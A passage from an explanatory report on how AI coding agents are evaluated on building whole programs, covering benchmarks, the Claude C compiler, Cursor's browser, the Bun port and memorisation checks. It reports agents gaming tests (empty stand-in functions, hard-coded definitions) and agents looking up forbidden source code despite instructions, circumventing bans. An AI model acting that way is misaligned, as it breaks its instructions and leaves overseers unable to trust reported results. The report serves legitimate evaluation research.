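A full pass is the better measure when other software will depend on the result and nobody will check it first. If an agent's version replaces a library that hundreds of programs use, a single changed behaviour may break some of those programs. The pass fraction is more useful when a programmer will finish the work, or when the agents are so weak that none would achieve a full pass.

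However, the pass fraction counts every test equally, so a calendar that loses all its appointments could still pass 90% of its tests if most of them check date formats. The evaluator also has to decide how to score runs that never got a verdict. Qwen3.8 Max's pass fraction on Zero2Repo is mediocre if those runs count as zero and perfect if they are excluded.

### Programs that must also be fast

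Zero2Repo's agents submit once and never learn which tests they failed. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents submit several times and see a verdict after each attempt. Its problems come from an online judge, a site where computer science students submit programs for automatic grading. The researchers started with about 2,800 candidates and kept 20 that involve building a project, such as an interpreter for the BASIC language or a bookstore management system.

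Unlike ProgramBench's tests, these tests enforce time and memory limits. They also account for only 80% of the score. The other 20% comes from a code review, in which scripts and a language model look for forbidden libraries and for solutions that exploit weak tests.

The overall acceptance rate was 27.38%, or 484 of 1,768 submissions. This rate differs from the share of problems solved, since an agent that solves a problem on its fourth submission has an acceptance rate of only 25% on that problem. The figure therefore isn't comparable with Zero2Repo's 44%.

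The best combination, GPT-5 in Codex, scored 77.85 out of 100, counting partial credit and the code review. That score mostly reflects problems for which Lu and colleagues gave the agents partial code. They label these problems "easy", and their averages imply that there were 15 of them and only five that started from scratch. On those five, GPT-5 in Codex scored 69.22 for the tests alone, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in GitHub Copilot scored 36.63, down from 71.10 on the easy problems.

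Wrong answers accounted for 41.86% of submissions, and another 13.91% were too slow. In the bookstore problem, some agents matched parts of keywords instead of whole ones, so a search for "math" also found "mathematics". In a contest-ranking problem, agents re-sorted all the teams after every update, even though each update moves only a few. Every agent that attempted a train-ticket system left out seat management.

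The code review found errors that no test of the program's output could have found. Some agents finished their work and saved it locally but never submitted it to the shared repository as required.

These scores date from February 2026 and come from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are weak evidence of how many of the problems a current model would solve.

### Requirements the agent has to ask for

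Lu and colleagues gave the agents a full description of each problem. In ICAE-Bench (July 2026), Peng and colleagues instead start with a vague request, and the agent has to get the missing requirements from a simulated customer. The benchmark has 480 tasks, 40 in each of 12 programming languages, and the original projects average about 35,500 lines of code.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases (38.2%), followed by GPT-5.5 (37.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (27.0%). Depending on the model, 1 to 13 of the 480 projects (at most 2.7%) passed every case. MiniMax M2.5 passed 0.8% of the cases, partly because in 189 projects it never wrote the script that the evaluators needed to run the tests.

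Information missing from the vague requests explains only part of the result. GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Opus 4.8 uncovered 69.6%, yet GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower. In a smaller trial on 50 short projects, Peng and colleagues included the stored answers in the vague request from the start, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original, well-organised document.

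Allowing more questions didn't reliably help either. GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the cases on those 50 projects when it could ask 8 questions, 37.4% with 16, and 34.4% with 24.

Peng and colleagues achieved a much larger gain by putting example cases in GLM-5.1's folder as ready-made test files that the agent could run. Its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it could already have obtained the same examples by asking for them. The result supports the earlier explanation of why models do so much better on MirrorCode, where they can run most of the tests, than on ProgramBench. The trial used one model and small projects. The example cases count towards the score, but Peng and colleagues report that the improvement extended to other cases too.

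They also provide better evidence than Zero2Repo that the harness matters. When they moved the models from Claude Code to OpenHands, another harness, all six scored lower on the 50 projects. Opus 4.8 dropped by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5 by 21.8, which reversed their order.

### Web applications graded in a browser

A short description of a web application usually leaves the design of the screens to the builder, so a fixed test script can't specify which buttons to press. Researchers therefore use a grader agent that works through the finished application in a browser.

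WebGen-Bench (2025) is an early benchmark of this kind. It has 101 instructions for building websites and 647 test cases, according to *WebGen-Agent* (2025). *Asuka-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o turns each instruction into test cases in plain language, and that a web-navigation agent, WebVoyager, carries them out on the finished site.

*WebGen-R1* (2026) reports separately how many sites appear on screen without errors and how many pass interactive checks, such as clicking buttons and submitting forms. WebGen-Bench scores depend on the grading models. WebGen-Agent used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to check functions and GPT-4o to rate appearance. Both are well behind current models, so scores from a newer grader might not be comparable with WebGen-Agent's.

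A model that writes tests from a short instruction may add requirements that the instruction never mentioned. For Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues had GPT-5 draft the tests, but two product managers then reviewed each task and checked every line against the specification. The test set has 50 applications and 473 tests, and each test averages about 11 steps. In one, the browser agent creates an account on a social network, writes a post, comments on it and signs out. The builder has up to five hours, a browser, and practice versions of payment and email services. An application's score is the share of its tests that it passes, and the overall score is the average across applications.

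In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of 16 models, at 61.8%. Across the top five models, only 8.8% of applications passed every test and 12.8% passed none, so the score should not be read as the share of applications built successfully. Among failed tests in applications that started, the most common problem was a missing feature (46.7%), followed by faults in signing up, logging in or assigning the right role (20.4%). GPT-5.3-Codex also scored much lower when applications had to connect to outside services, with 71.25% on those that needed neither email nor payments and 29.58% on those that needed both.

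Models that used the browser more during the build, presumably to try out their own applications, tended to score higher. GPT-5.2 used it almost three times as often as GPT-5.2-Codex and scored 53.5%, compared with 37.9%. This is only a correlation, and better models may be more likely to check their work.

Scores have risen a lot since then. On 3 December 2026, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 first at 83.52%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 80.88% and Gemini 4 Neon at 80.23%, all in OpenHands. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.48% and cost $3.23 per application, compared with $22.13 for Fable 5.2. The top eight models were within six points. In March the leading scores had standard errors of four to five points, so the order at the top is probably unreliable.

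The grading also changed between March and December. Until 23 November, an application passed a test if at least 90% of the steps succeeded. A calendar could therefore pass a ten-step test even if it failed the last step, such as still showing the appointment after the user signed back in. Now every step must succeed. The change affects only tests with ten or more steps, because a single failure in a shorter test already brought the success rate below 90%.

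Vals AI also introduced a newer browser agent and a second model that reviews each failed check, so that a mistake by the browser agent doesn't count against the application. The second model doesn't review passes, so it can't correct false ones. When Vals AI applied the new rules to applications that the models had already built, all the scores fell. The rise from 61.8% to 83.52% therefore probably understates how much the models improved. Even so, Vals AI reports that no model consistently builds applications that pass every test.

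The tasks in *ViBench* come from records of real use across 15 applications. They describe only what the user wants and let the builder choose the web framework and database, which Tran and colleagues prescribe. An automatic evaluator adapts to whatever the builder produces and tests it through a browser.

Browser grading adds another source of error, and Tran and colleagues found that some grading models agreed with people far less than others did. But with a fixed grader, most of the variation in their scores came from the builder. They had three models build the same six applications five times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 19% across its five builds. When the researchers graded one set of its applications five times, the average was 38%. The repeated grades were close together, so that set was probably unusually good. A benchmark that runs each task once could overrate a model because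 of similar luck, although the effect should be smaller across 50 applications than across six.

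## Judging a single large project

Some of the best-known agent-built programs come from one-off projects, in which a company or researcher sets agents to work on a single very large task and publishes an account of the work. The budget can be far larger than would be practical for each task in a 200-task benchmark. But there is only one result, and the people reporting it usually chose the task and the tests themselves. They often also work for a company that sells the model or the harness.

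Seven questions help to work out what such an account means:

1. What did the prompt and the environment supply? An agent with a design document or a copy of the relevant standards has less to work out than one with a single sentence.
2. What tests or reference programs could the agents use? The gap between ProgramBench and MirrorCode suggests that this matters a great deal.
3. How often did people intervene? Someone who never touches the code may still rewrite the prompt, add tests or restart agents that are stuck.
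4. Which existing libraries does the software use? A program "from scratch" may leave some of the hardest work to code that people wrote years ago.
5. What did it cost, in money and in the time of the people involved?
6. What did outsiders find when they ran it? A screenshot shows one page on one machine.
7. How many attempts went unreported? An announcement looks the same whether the agents succeeded once in one attempt or once in fifty.

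Three projects from 2026 have public accounts detailed enough to answer most of these.

### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the programming language C. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

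Carlini asked for an optimising compiler with no dependencies that was compatible with GCC, the standard open-source compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel. He specified a few points of the internal design and left the rest to the agents.

The harness is a short script that runs Claude Code in a loop, starting a new session with the same prompt whenever one ends. The agent is instructed to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and continue until the result is perfect. On ProgramBench, agents often stopped with hours left and much of the program missing, but here a new session continues the work when an agent stops. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents keep progress notes for later sessions.

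Agents choose their own tasks, with no agent assigning the work. An agent claims a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control system makes the second one choose another. When an agent finishes, it merges its code with the other agents' code and deletes its text file. Carlini also gave some agents ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation or criticising the design.

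This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder because it is effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again. Halving the number of files to check each time would find one bad file among a thousand in about ten builds (2^10 = 1,024). Different agents could then fix bugs in different files, although some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together.

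Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention. They did write the code that way, but he put most of his own effort into the tests and feedback, which he changed when the agents got into trouble. For example, he added the GCC comparison, and near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks to stop that. The agents might well have stalled without these changes, so the compiler is partly the work of an expert who watched where they failed.

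Carlini is unusually open about the compiler's limitations. Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that phase must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler needed more than 60, so it calls GCC for that part. The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's. Even with every optimisation on, the compiled programs are less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed.

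He reports that he had given the same project to previous Claude 4 models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it couldn't compile any large, real software projects. He doesn't say how many times he ran the project with Opus 4.6.

The most useful outside assessment comes from Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang. After studying the source code and its history, Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, called it a "competent textbook implementation", something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He found a sensible architecture with good design documents and nothing new. (He also thinks the agents drew heavily on GCC and LLVM code from Claude's training data, which is a separate problem.)

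Lattner's main criticism is that the agents seem to have worked towards passing tests. The compiler apparently doesn't read the system's header files, which describe the functions in the operating system's libraries. Instead, the agents hard-coded the definitions their tests needed. Lattner takes this as a sign that the compiler won't work well on programs outside its tests, and says its list of reported bugs appears to confirm that.

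Carlini's list of successes isn't conclusive, because it includes SQLite and Redis, which he had also given the agents to practise on. Testing the compiler on a program that nobody had tried during the project would give better evidence, and Carlini invites readers to try their own. A 99% pass rate is also less reassuring for a compiler than for most software, because a compiler bug can silently introduce faults into other people's programs.

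### Cursor's web browser

A month earlier, the coding company Cursor had announced a web browser. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, says in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents built it "from scratch" in close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. According to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents, running on GPT-5.2, had worked for the whole week without human intervention. Truell's post got more than six million views.

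Lin's first arrangement resembled Carlini's. The agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file with locks. But they held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. A version without locks ran more smoothly, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

An arrangement with separate roles worked better. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Lin had also tried an "integrator" to control quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more bottlenecks than it removed.

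Two days after the announcement, a developer published *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), which describes an attempt to build the browser from its public source code. The compiler stopped with 34 errors. The developer also found that the project's automatic checks were failing and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor had published no build instructions and hadn't said which version produced its screenshots.

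By 19 January, Cursor had added instructions, and the independent programmer Simon Willison used them to get a working browser window on a Mac. In his own post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) said he was impressed. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own site was legible, but a closing quotation mark was repeated in the wrong places.

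The two reports are compatible because they describe versions three days apart. When Cursor announced the browser, it didn't build, so it failed to meet even the weakest standard of "working". It did build a few days later. A judge that decides whether agents should continue evidently doesn't guarantee that their code compiles. Removing the quality-control role may also have contributed to the failure.

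On the forum Hacker News, nindalf also disputed Truell's claim that the browser's rendering engine was "from scratch", with its own HTML parsing and a custom virtual machine for JavaScript. The commenter listed three libraries the project used. Two of them, html5ever and cssparser, come from the existing browser engine Servo, and the third, rquickjs, gives Rust programs access to an existing JavaScript engine. Using these libraries seems inconsistent with what Truell wrote about HTML and JavaScript.

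But nindalf overstated the case in concluding that the browser was just Servo with extra steps. After reading a page's HTML and CSS, a browser still has to lay out the page and draw it. Willison thought the obvious drawing faults showed that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine.

Cursor's later account was more modest. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin says that Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser and expected imperfections in the code. He also says the agents made "the vast majority of the commits" (saved changes), which is a weaker claim than a week without intervention because it allows for some human commits. Another Cursor engineer told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome and use the browser instead.

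The project included copies of official web standards, so the agents had detailed specifications, but Lin describes no tests for whether a page looked right. He mentions trillions of tokens but no price. The Decoder listed three other Cursor projects that were unfinished in January, including a copy of Excel with 1.6 million lines of code and a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million. Judging how often this method succeeds would also require knowing how those projects turned out.

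The size of Cursor's browser was a poor guide to the difficulty of the task. The developer who couldn't build it later made a smaller browser with a single agent in three days. Willison reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) that the smaller browser displays HTML and CSS in 20,000 lines and uses no outside Rust libraries. He puts Cursor's version at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The two browsers may not have the same features, and a person directed the single agent throughout, so this isn't a fair test of one agent against hundreds.

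Cursor's result is consistent with the view of Gregory Terzian, who works on Servo and comments as polyglotfacto. He argues that AI can't write a browser engine unsupervised and that an expert in web standards should draft the architecture. But a single experiment with a January model can't show that later models will also fail.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and that he used a pre-release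 version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop for one kind of job, such as translating files, removing compiler errors or fixing failed tests. Typically one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The first full translation had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the workflow divided among the agents.

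Sumner supervised the work on most of the 11 days. He read the agents' output and changed the workflow when something went wrong, but rarely corrected code by hand. Early on, some agents ran version-control commands that interfered with the others' work, so he banned those commands. Later, agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the affected functions with empty stand-ins. They tended to justify their workarounds in long comments, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

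Before merging the new version, Sumner required it to pass Bun's entire test suite on six platforms. On Linux alone, the suite makes almost 1.4 million checks. He says nobody removed or skipped any tests, and he confirmed that they were running.

The new version still introduced 19 known regressions, faults that the old one didn't have. In one, the Zig code did some necessary work inside a check. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of release builds, so the work was skipped and live page updates broke for some users. In another, an agent had put in a temporary number and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The agents had worked directly towards passing the test suite, so faults like these are better evidence of what the tests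 missed than the perfect score is. Sumner's team has fixed all 19.

There is much better evidence of everyday use for the Rust version of Bun than for the compiler or the browser. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and its startup became 10% faster on Linux. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that the copy of Claude Code on his machine contained the Rust version, which Bun's own users could then get only as a test release. Claude Code has the same owner as Bun, but it runs on millions of computers, where serious faults would be hard to hide. The database company Prisma also used the Rust version for a public beta and told Sumner that it had handled the earlier memory and connection problems.

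### Why a port is a much less open task

The Bun project produced more code than the C compiler and cost about eight times as much, but it was a far less open-ended task because the agent was translating existing code. If the agent were translating a calendar app, the original code would already contain the rule for what happens in February to an event that repeats on the 31st, so the agent wouldn't have to discover or choose one.

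The agents had little freedom over how to write the software either. Sumner wanted the Rust code to look as if a machine had translated it from Zig, with the same architecture, so that his team would still recognise it. The reviewing agents could compare each new file with an original that people had used for years. Sumner's team had written the test suite in TypeScript, so it carried over unchanged.

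The Bun port is still valuable. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and says the realistic alternative was not to do it at all. Lattner had predicted in February that AI would increasingly do the work of rewriting and translating software, and the port supports that prediction. It is much weaker evidence that an agent could have designed Bun.

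### What one success can show

A well-documented project can show that a task is possible under stated conditions. Carlini showed that Opus 4.6 could write a compiler that could build Linux, given extensive tests, GCC for comparison and an expert who improved the tests along the way. That one success refutes the claim that current models can't do this at all. Newer models won't change that result, but they may succeed where Opus 4.6 failed, such as on the 16-bit code.

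What a single project can't provide is a success rate. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time will still succeed on its first attempt one time in ten. If several teams try similar projects and only the successful ones publish, the chance of an impressive announcement is much higher. With 20 independent attempts at a 10% success rate, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

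The choice of project causes a similar problem. C and the web have detailed public standards, and Bun had its own code and tests. Agents do best when they can check their own progress, so people who want an impressive demonstration have good reason to choose projects like these. Success on them is weak evidence that agents can build software from a one-sentence request.

Repeating each project would show how often it succeeds, but twenty runs would cost about $400,000 for the compiler and $3.3 million for Bun, not counting pay for the engineers who supervised them.

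## Checking for overlap with open-source code seen in training

The target programs in ProgramBench, MirrorCode and Zero2Repo all come from open-source projects, and AI companies train language models on large amounts of public code. An agent that rebuilds the calendar program calcurse may therefore have seen calcurse's source code in training, and part of its score may come from memory. How much this matters depends on what the agent remembers and what the score is for.

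### What an agent might remember

An agent may remember a project's code and reproduce whole passages of it. Or it may remember only how the project works. Such an agent would write its own calendar code but would already know what calcurse does in February with an event that repeats on the 31st. Agents also have general skill from similar projects, so they know common ways to store repeating events even if they have never seen calcurse.

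Someone who only wants another TOML parser may not care where the agent's knowledge came from, although copied text can carry the original's licence conditions. The source matters a lot to a forecaster who wants to know whether agents can build something new, because a new program has no original to remember. General skill doesn't inflate the score for that purpose, since the agent will still have it on a new project, but it may help less with an unusual program than with another parser.

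Remembering how a program behaves probably inflates ProgramBench scores more than Zero2Repo scores, because an agent that remembers an obscure option doesn't have to discover it by experiment.

### Asking the model for the source

The most direct check is to give a model the beginning of a file and see whether it continues with the original code. A long exact match is hard to explain unless the model memorized the code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to existing code, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes almost word for word.

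Shorter matches are ambiguous because many functions have one obvious way to write them. Meeus and colleagues therefore compared two versions of the same model, saved before and after a stage of training that included the code in question. They gave each version a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. The later version of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions almost word for word. The earlier version reproduced 1.2%, and just 0.5% were functions that only the later version reproduced. Testing the later version alone would have overstated the effect of that training stage about threefold.

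If a model fails to reproduce the text, it may still remember what the code does. To test this, the researchers had a coding agent write about ten inputs for each function and run both the original and the model's version on them. They then calculated

functional similarity = inputs with identical results / inputs tried,

where "results" covers returned values, errors, files written and other effects. They looked for functions where the later version scored at least 0.8, the earlier version scored less, and the text was not a close match. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version wrote a differently structured function with the same logic, which matched on 80% of the inputs. The earlier version's function matched on none.

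Across four open models, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all these conditions. In OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the researchers flagged by running them, so checking only for copied text can miss most of the code behaviour that a model has memorised.

These percentages don't measure how much a benchmark score would change. The functions were only 10 to 50 lines long, and the models were much weaker than those at the top of the leaderboards. The later version had also trained on other code, so better general skill may explain some of its matches.

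Memory and skill are also hard to separate in principle. OLMo-3-32B reproduced the behaviour of some Python functions but not their text. These functions had an average of 83 differently worded close variants in the training data, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. A model that has seen 83 versions of the same logic may have learned it much as a programmer would.

### MirrorCode's memorisation screen

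Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen, which suggests that an agent can rebuild a program without the kind of memory the screen detects. Models also failed to rebuild some programs for which Epoch AI found evidence of memorisation, so such memory isn't always enough.

Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them. Rein and the other developers expect the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to code that models haven't seen. They may be right, but the screen is fairly weak evidence. Even if memorisation doubled a model's chance of success, models would still sometimes succeed without it and fail with it. It would help to compare how often models succeeded with and without signs of memorisation, on programs of similar difficulty.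 A screen that looks only for remembered text would also miss cases where a model remembers how a program behaves.

### Comparing the finished program with the original

Another check is to look for passages in the agent's finished work that also appear in the original. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 models on 186 tasks. Like Zero2Repo, its benchmark gives the agent a written specification and an empty folder, and requires a full pass.

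They divide each code file into tokens and take every run of 12 consecutive tokens. If G is the collection of these runs in the agent's code and R is the collection in the original, the overlap is

|G ∩ R| / |G|.

If the agent's code has 2,000 such runs and 1,200 of them also appear in the original, the overlap is 60%. The percentage is of the agent's code, not the original, so a short program copied from a small part of a large project can score 100%. A long program with a small copied core will score low, even if that core handles the hardest part of the task.

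These are the results for seven of the models, with one run per task for the overlap and four for the pass rates:

| Model | Full passes | Tasks above 50% overlap | Tasks above 75% | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 | 10 | 98% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 | 8 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 2 | 1 | 92% |
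| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 4 | 2 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 0 | 0 | 33% |

The other six models had no tasks above 50% either. Eight models worked from the same specifications and never exceeded 33%, so it is unlikely that the specifications alone forced the similar code. The agents had no internet access, so they can't have downloaded the originals. Some of the Claude models have evidently memorized large parts of some projects.

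It is less clear that this memory improved their scores. Opus 5's pass rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on its 25 high-overlap tasks than on the rest. Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher on its own high-overlap tasks, and Fable 5's was 0.6 points lower. With only 25 tasks in one group, the standard error of Opus 5's difference is roughly 9 points, so even the largest gap could be due to chance.

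The figures also give a rough estimate of how much copying could have raised Opus 5's overall score. If Opus 5 had passed its high-overlap tasks at the same rate as the others, its score would have been only about 1.3 points lower (25/186 × 9.6). But the remembered projects may be harder than the others, in which case memory helped more than this comparison suggests. In the most extreme case, Opus 5 would have failed all 25 without memory, including the roughly 19 it passed, and its score would have fallen by about 10 points, to roughly 57%.

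Opus 4.8 scored 29 points higher than Opus 4.6, and its high-overlap tasks account for at most about 7 of those points. The rest could come from sources such as better skill, a higher reasoning setting, or memorization that this check can't detect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is further evidence that a model can do well without copying much text.

Remembering the original code may matter more when the specification is incomplete. Ding and colleagues also ran NL2Repo-Bench, which uses the original projects' own tests, and found that every model except Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored about 10%. They suggest that missing requirements and overly strict tests make many of its tasks effectively unsolvable. An agent that remembers the original project could fill in the missing requirements, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 had the most high-overlap tasks on E2E-SWE. But they are also the two strongest models on E2E-SWE,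 and Opus 4.8 scored only about 10% on NL2Repo-Bench despite having almost as many high-overlap tasks.

### Forcing another language

To test whether agents were copying remembered code, Yang and colleagues repeated the ProgramBench test but required each agent to use a different programming language from the original program's. An agent can't paste remembered C code into a Python program, so scores should have fallen broadly if copied text explained much of the performance.

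Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that models are poor at choosing the programming language that suits them, so the rule may have pushed some towards one they use better. Python's share of the programs rose from 36% to 51%.

These results are harder to interpret because GPT-5.4 already wrote 79% of its programs in Python when it had a free choice. None of the original programs is in Python, so the rule can have affected at most 21% of its runs. If the 4.2% gain is in percentage points and came entirely from those runs, they improved by about 20 points on average. That seems like a lot, so ordinary variation between runs may be a better explanation.

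Opus 4.6 and 4.7 normally preferred Rust and Go, the languages of many of the originals, so the rule affected them much more. Their lower scores could mean that they had been relying on remembered code, or simply that they are better at Rust and Go than at the languages they had to switch to.

A model whose score doesn't fall may still be using its memory. It could remember the C source and translate it, or remember only the program's behaviour, which is the same in any language. Scores in MirrorCode's assigned languages are also ambiguous, because a model that does worse in Ada may just know less Ada. One way to separate memory from weakness in Ada would be to check whether switching from Go to Ada lowers the score more when the original program is in Go than when it is in C. General weakness in Ada should affect both groups about equally.

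### Renaming the project

Zero2Repo renames projects, which removes the easiest clue to what the agent is copying. The one-time-password library pyotp becomes "Otpkit", and the language-processing toolkit NLTK becomes "Lingora". A scan checks the public documents for leftover names, using a list of terms for each project. The tests use the new function names, so an agent that copies remembered code also has to adapt it.

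Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the disguise is imperfect. The combination of features in Zero2Repo's detailed documents may be as recognisable as the original name. Some of the new names also reveal a lot about the original project, such as "Git Orbulk" for git-lfs.

Renaming a project makes it harder for an agent to use code it remembers from training, but doesn't show how much the agent relied on that memory. To measure that, researchers would at least have to run each task under both the old and new names, and the comparison would show only how much the name helps. Renaming may also become less effective, because the Zero2Repo paper lists the original project for every task and future models may train on that list.

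### Choosing recent or private projects

A model can't have memorized a project that was first published after the model's training data was collected. Using only such projects is the most convincing protection on this list, but it is temporary, because the next model's training data may include them. A recent project may also resemble older ones. For example, a new TOML parser follows the same TOML standard as older parsers.

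A "private" program can be one whose source code has never been public, or one whose benchmark task is kept private. Models are unlikely to have seen source code that was never public. MirrorCode has three target programs that are private in the second sense. Epoch AI keeps their tasks private, which stops AI companies from training on those particular tests, but models may still have seen the underlying programs if those are open source.

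Zero2Repo offers a rough comparison between better-known and less-known projects. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose famous projects for the first 11 tasks, expecting models to have seen them, and the other six are more obscure. The paper gives the number of full passes for each task but doesn't compare the two groups. Adding up its figures gives:

| Projects | Runs | Full passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
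| First 11, well known | 198 | 100 | 51% |
| Other six | 108 | 34 | 31% |

One would expect this pattern if memory helped, but the two groups differ in other ways. Eight of the 11 famous projects are in Python, which models tend to write well. Of the other six, two are in C, one is in Zig, and only one uses any Python. These six also have more hidden tests on average (371 versus 324), which makes a full pass less likely.

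Difficulty also varies widely within each group. Click is one of the best-known Python projects, but only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and harness fully passed its task. Thirteen passed the task based on zroar, a little-known Zig library for compressed sets of numbers. Leaving out the navigation-filter task, which no combination passed, would raise the obscure group's pass rate from 31% to 38%.

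The 306 runs cover only 17 projects, so they are a much smaller sample than they appear to be. If each project counts as one observation, the gap is 19 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance. The strongest combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, failed one task in each group. Yang and colleagues think scores on the famous projects are probably higher than they would be on unseen ones, which is plausible but can't be shown from these results.

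The comparison by Meeus and colleagues avoids this problem because it tests both versions of the model on the same functions. But the earlier version had already been trained on some of the code, so for those functions the experiment measures the effect of training on it again. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment for whole programs. It would require training two large models that differ only in whether their training data included certain projects, which would be very expensive.

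An option that takes less work might be to change some of the rules of a well-known program. For example, researchers could specify a version of calcurse that handles February differently and ask the same model to build both it and the original. The two would be about equally difficult to build, but a model that reproduced the original's February rule from memory would get the altered version wrong. If the model did much worse on the altered version, it was probably relying on memory.

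### Cutting off the internet

An agent with internet access can look up the original code instead of remembering it. To find out how often this happens on ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access and told them not to look for the source code. Nine AI judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then read the agents' commands to check whether they had found the source or submitted a wrapper around the original program. A task counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

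The judges flagged violations in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, 79–95% of the violations involved looking up the project's source code. Some agents copied the project's public repository. Others installed the project with a package manager, a tool for downloading published software, and read the source code that the installation left on the computer.

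For the three models that cheated most, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks. This sounds worse than it may be, because one dissenter among nine is presumably enough to count as disagreement. If each judge independently made a mistake on 5% of tasks, at least one would be wrong on

1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 37%

of them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.57 overall, which is moderate.

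Many of the judges' disagreements were about what counts as cheating. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of other people's libraries on the computer. Five judges classed this as source lookup, and four considered it legitimate because the agent hadn't read the source code of handlr itself. On another task, the same model read the public documentation for the project's package. Only four judges objected, so the task wasn't flagged. A slightly different definition of cheating could therefore change the reported rates, even with perfectly careful judges.

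Yang and colleagues blocked internet access entirely after more capable models kept finding ways around bans on specific behaviours, such as downloading the source through a package manager instead of from the project's website. Blocking access prevents lookup much more reliably, as long as nobody leaves a copy of the original on the machine, but it has no effect on what the model memorized during training.

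### Was the C compiler a "clean-room" project?

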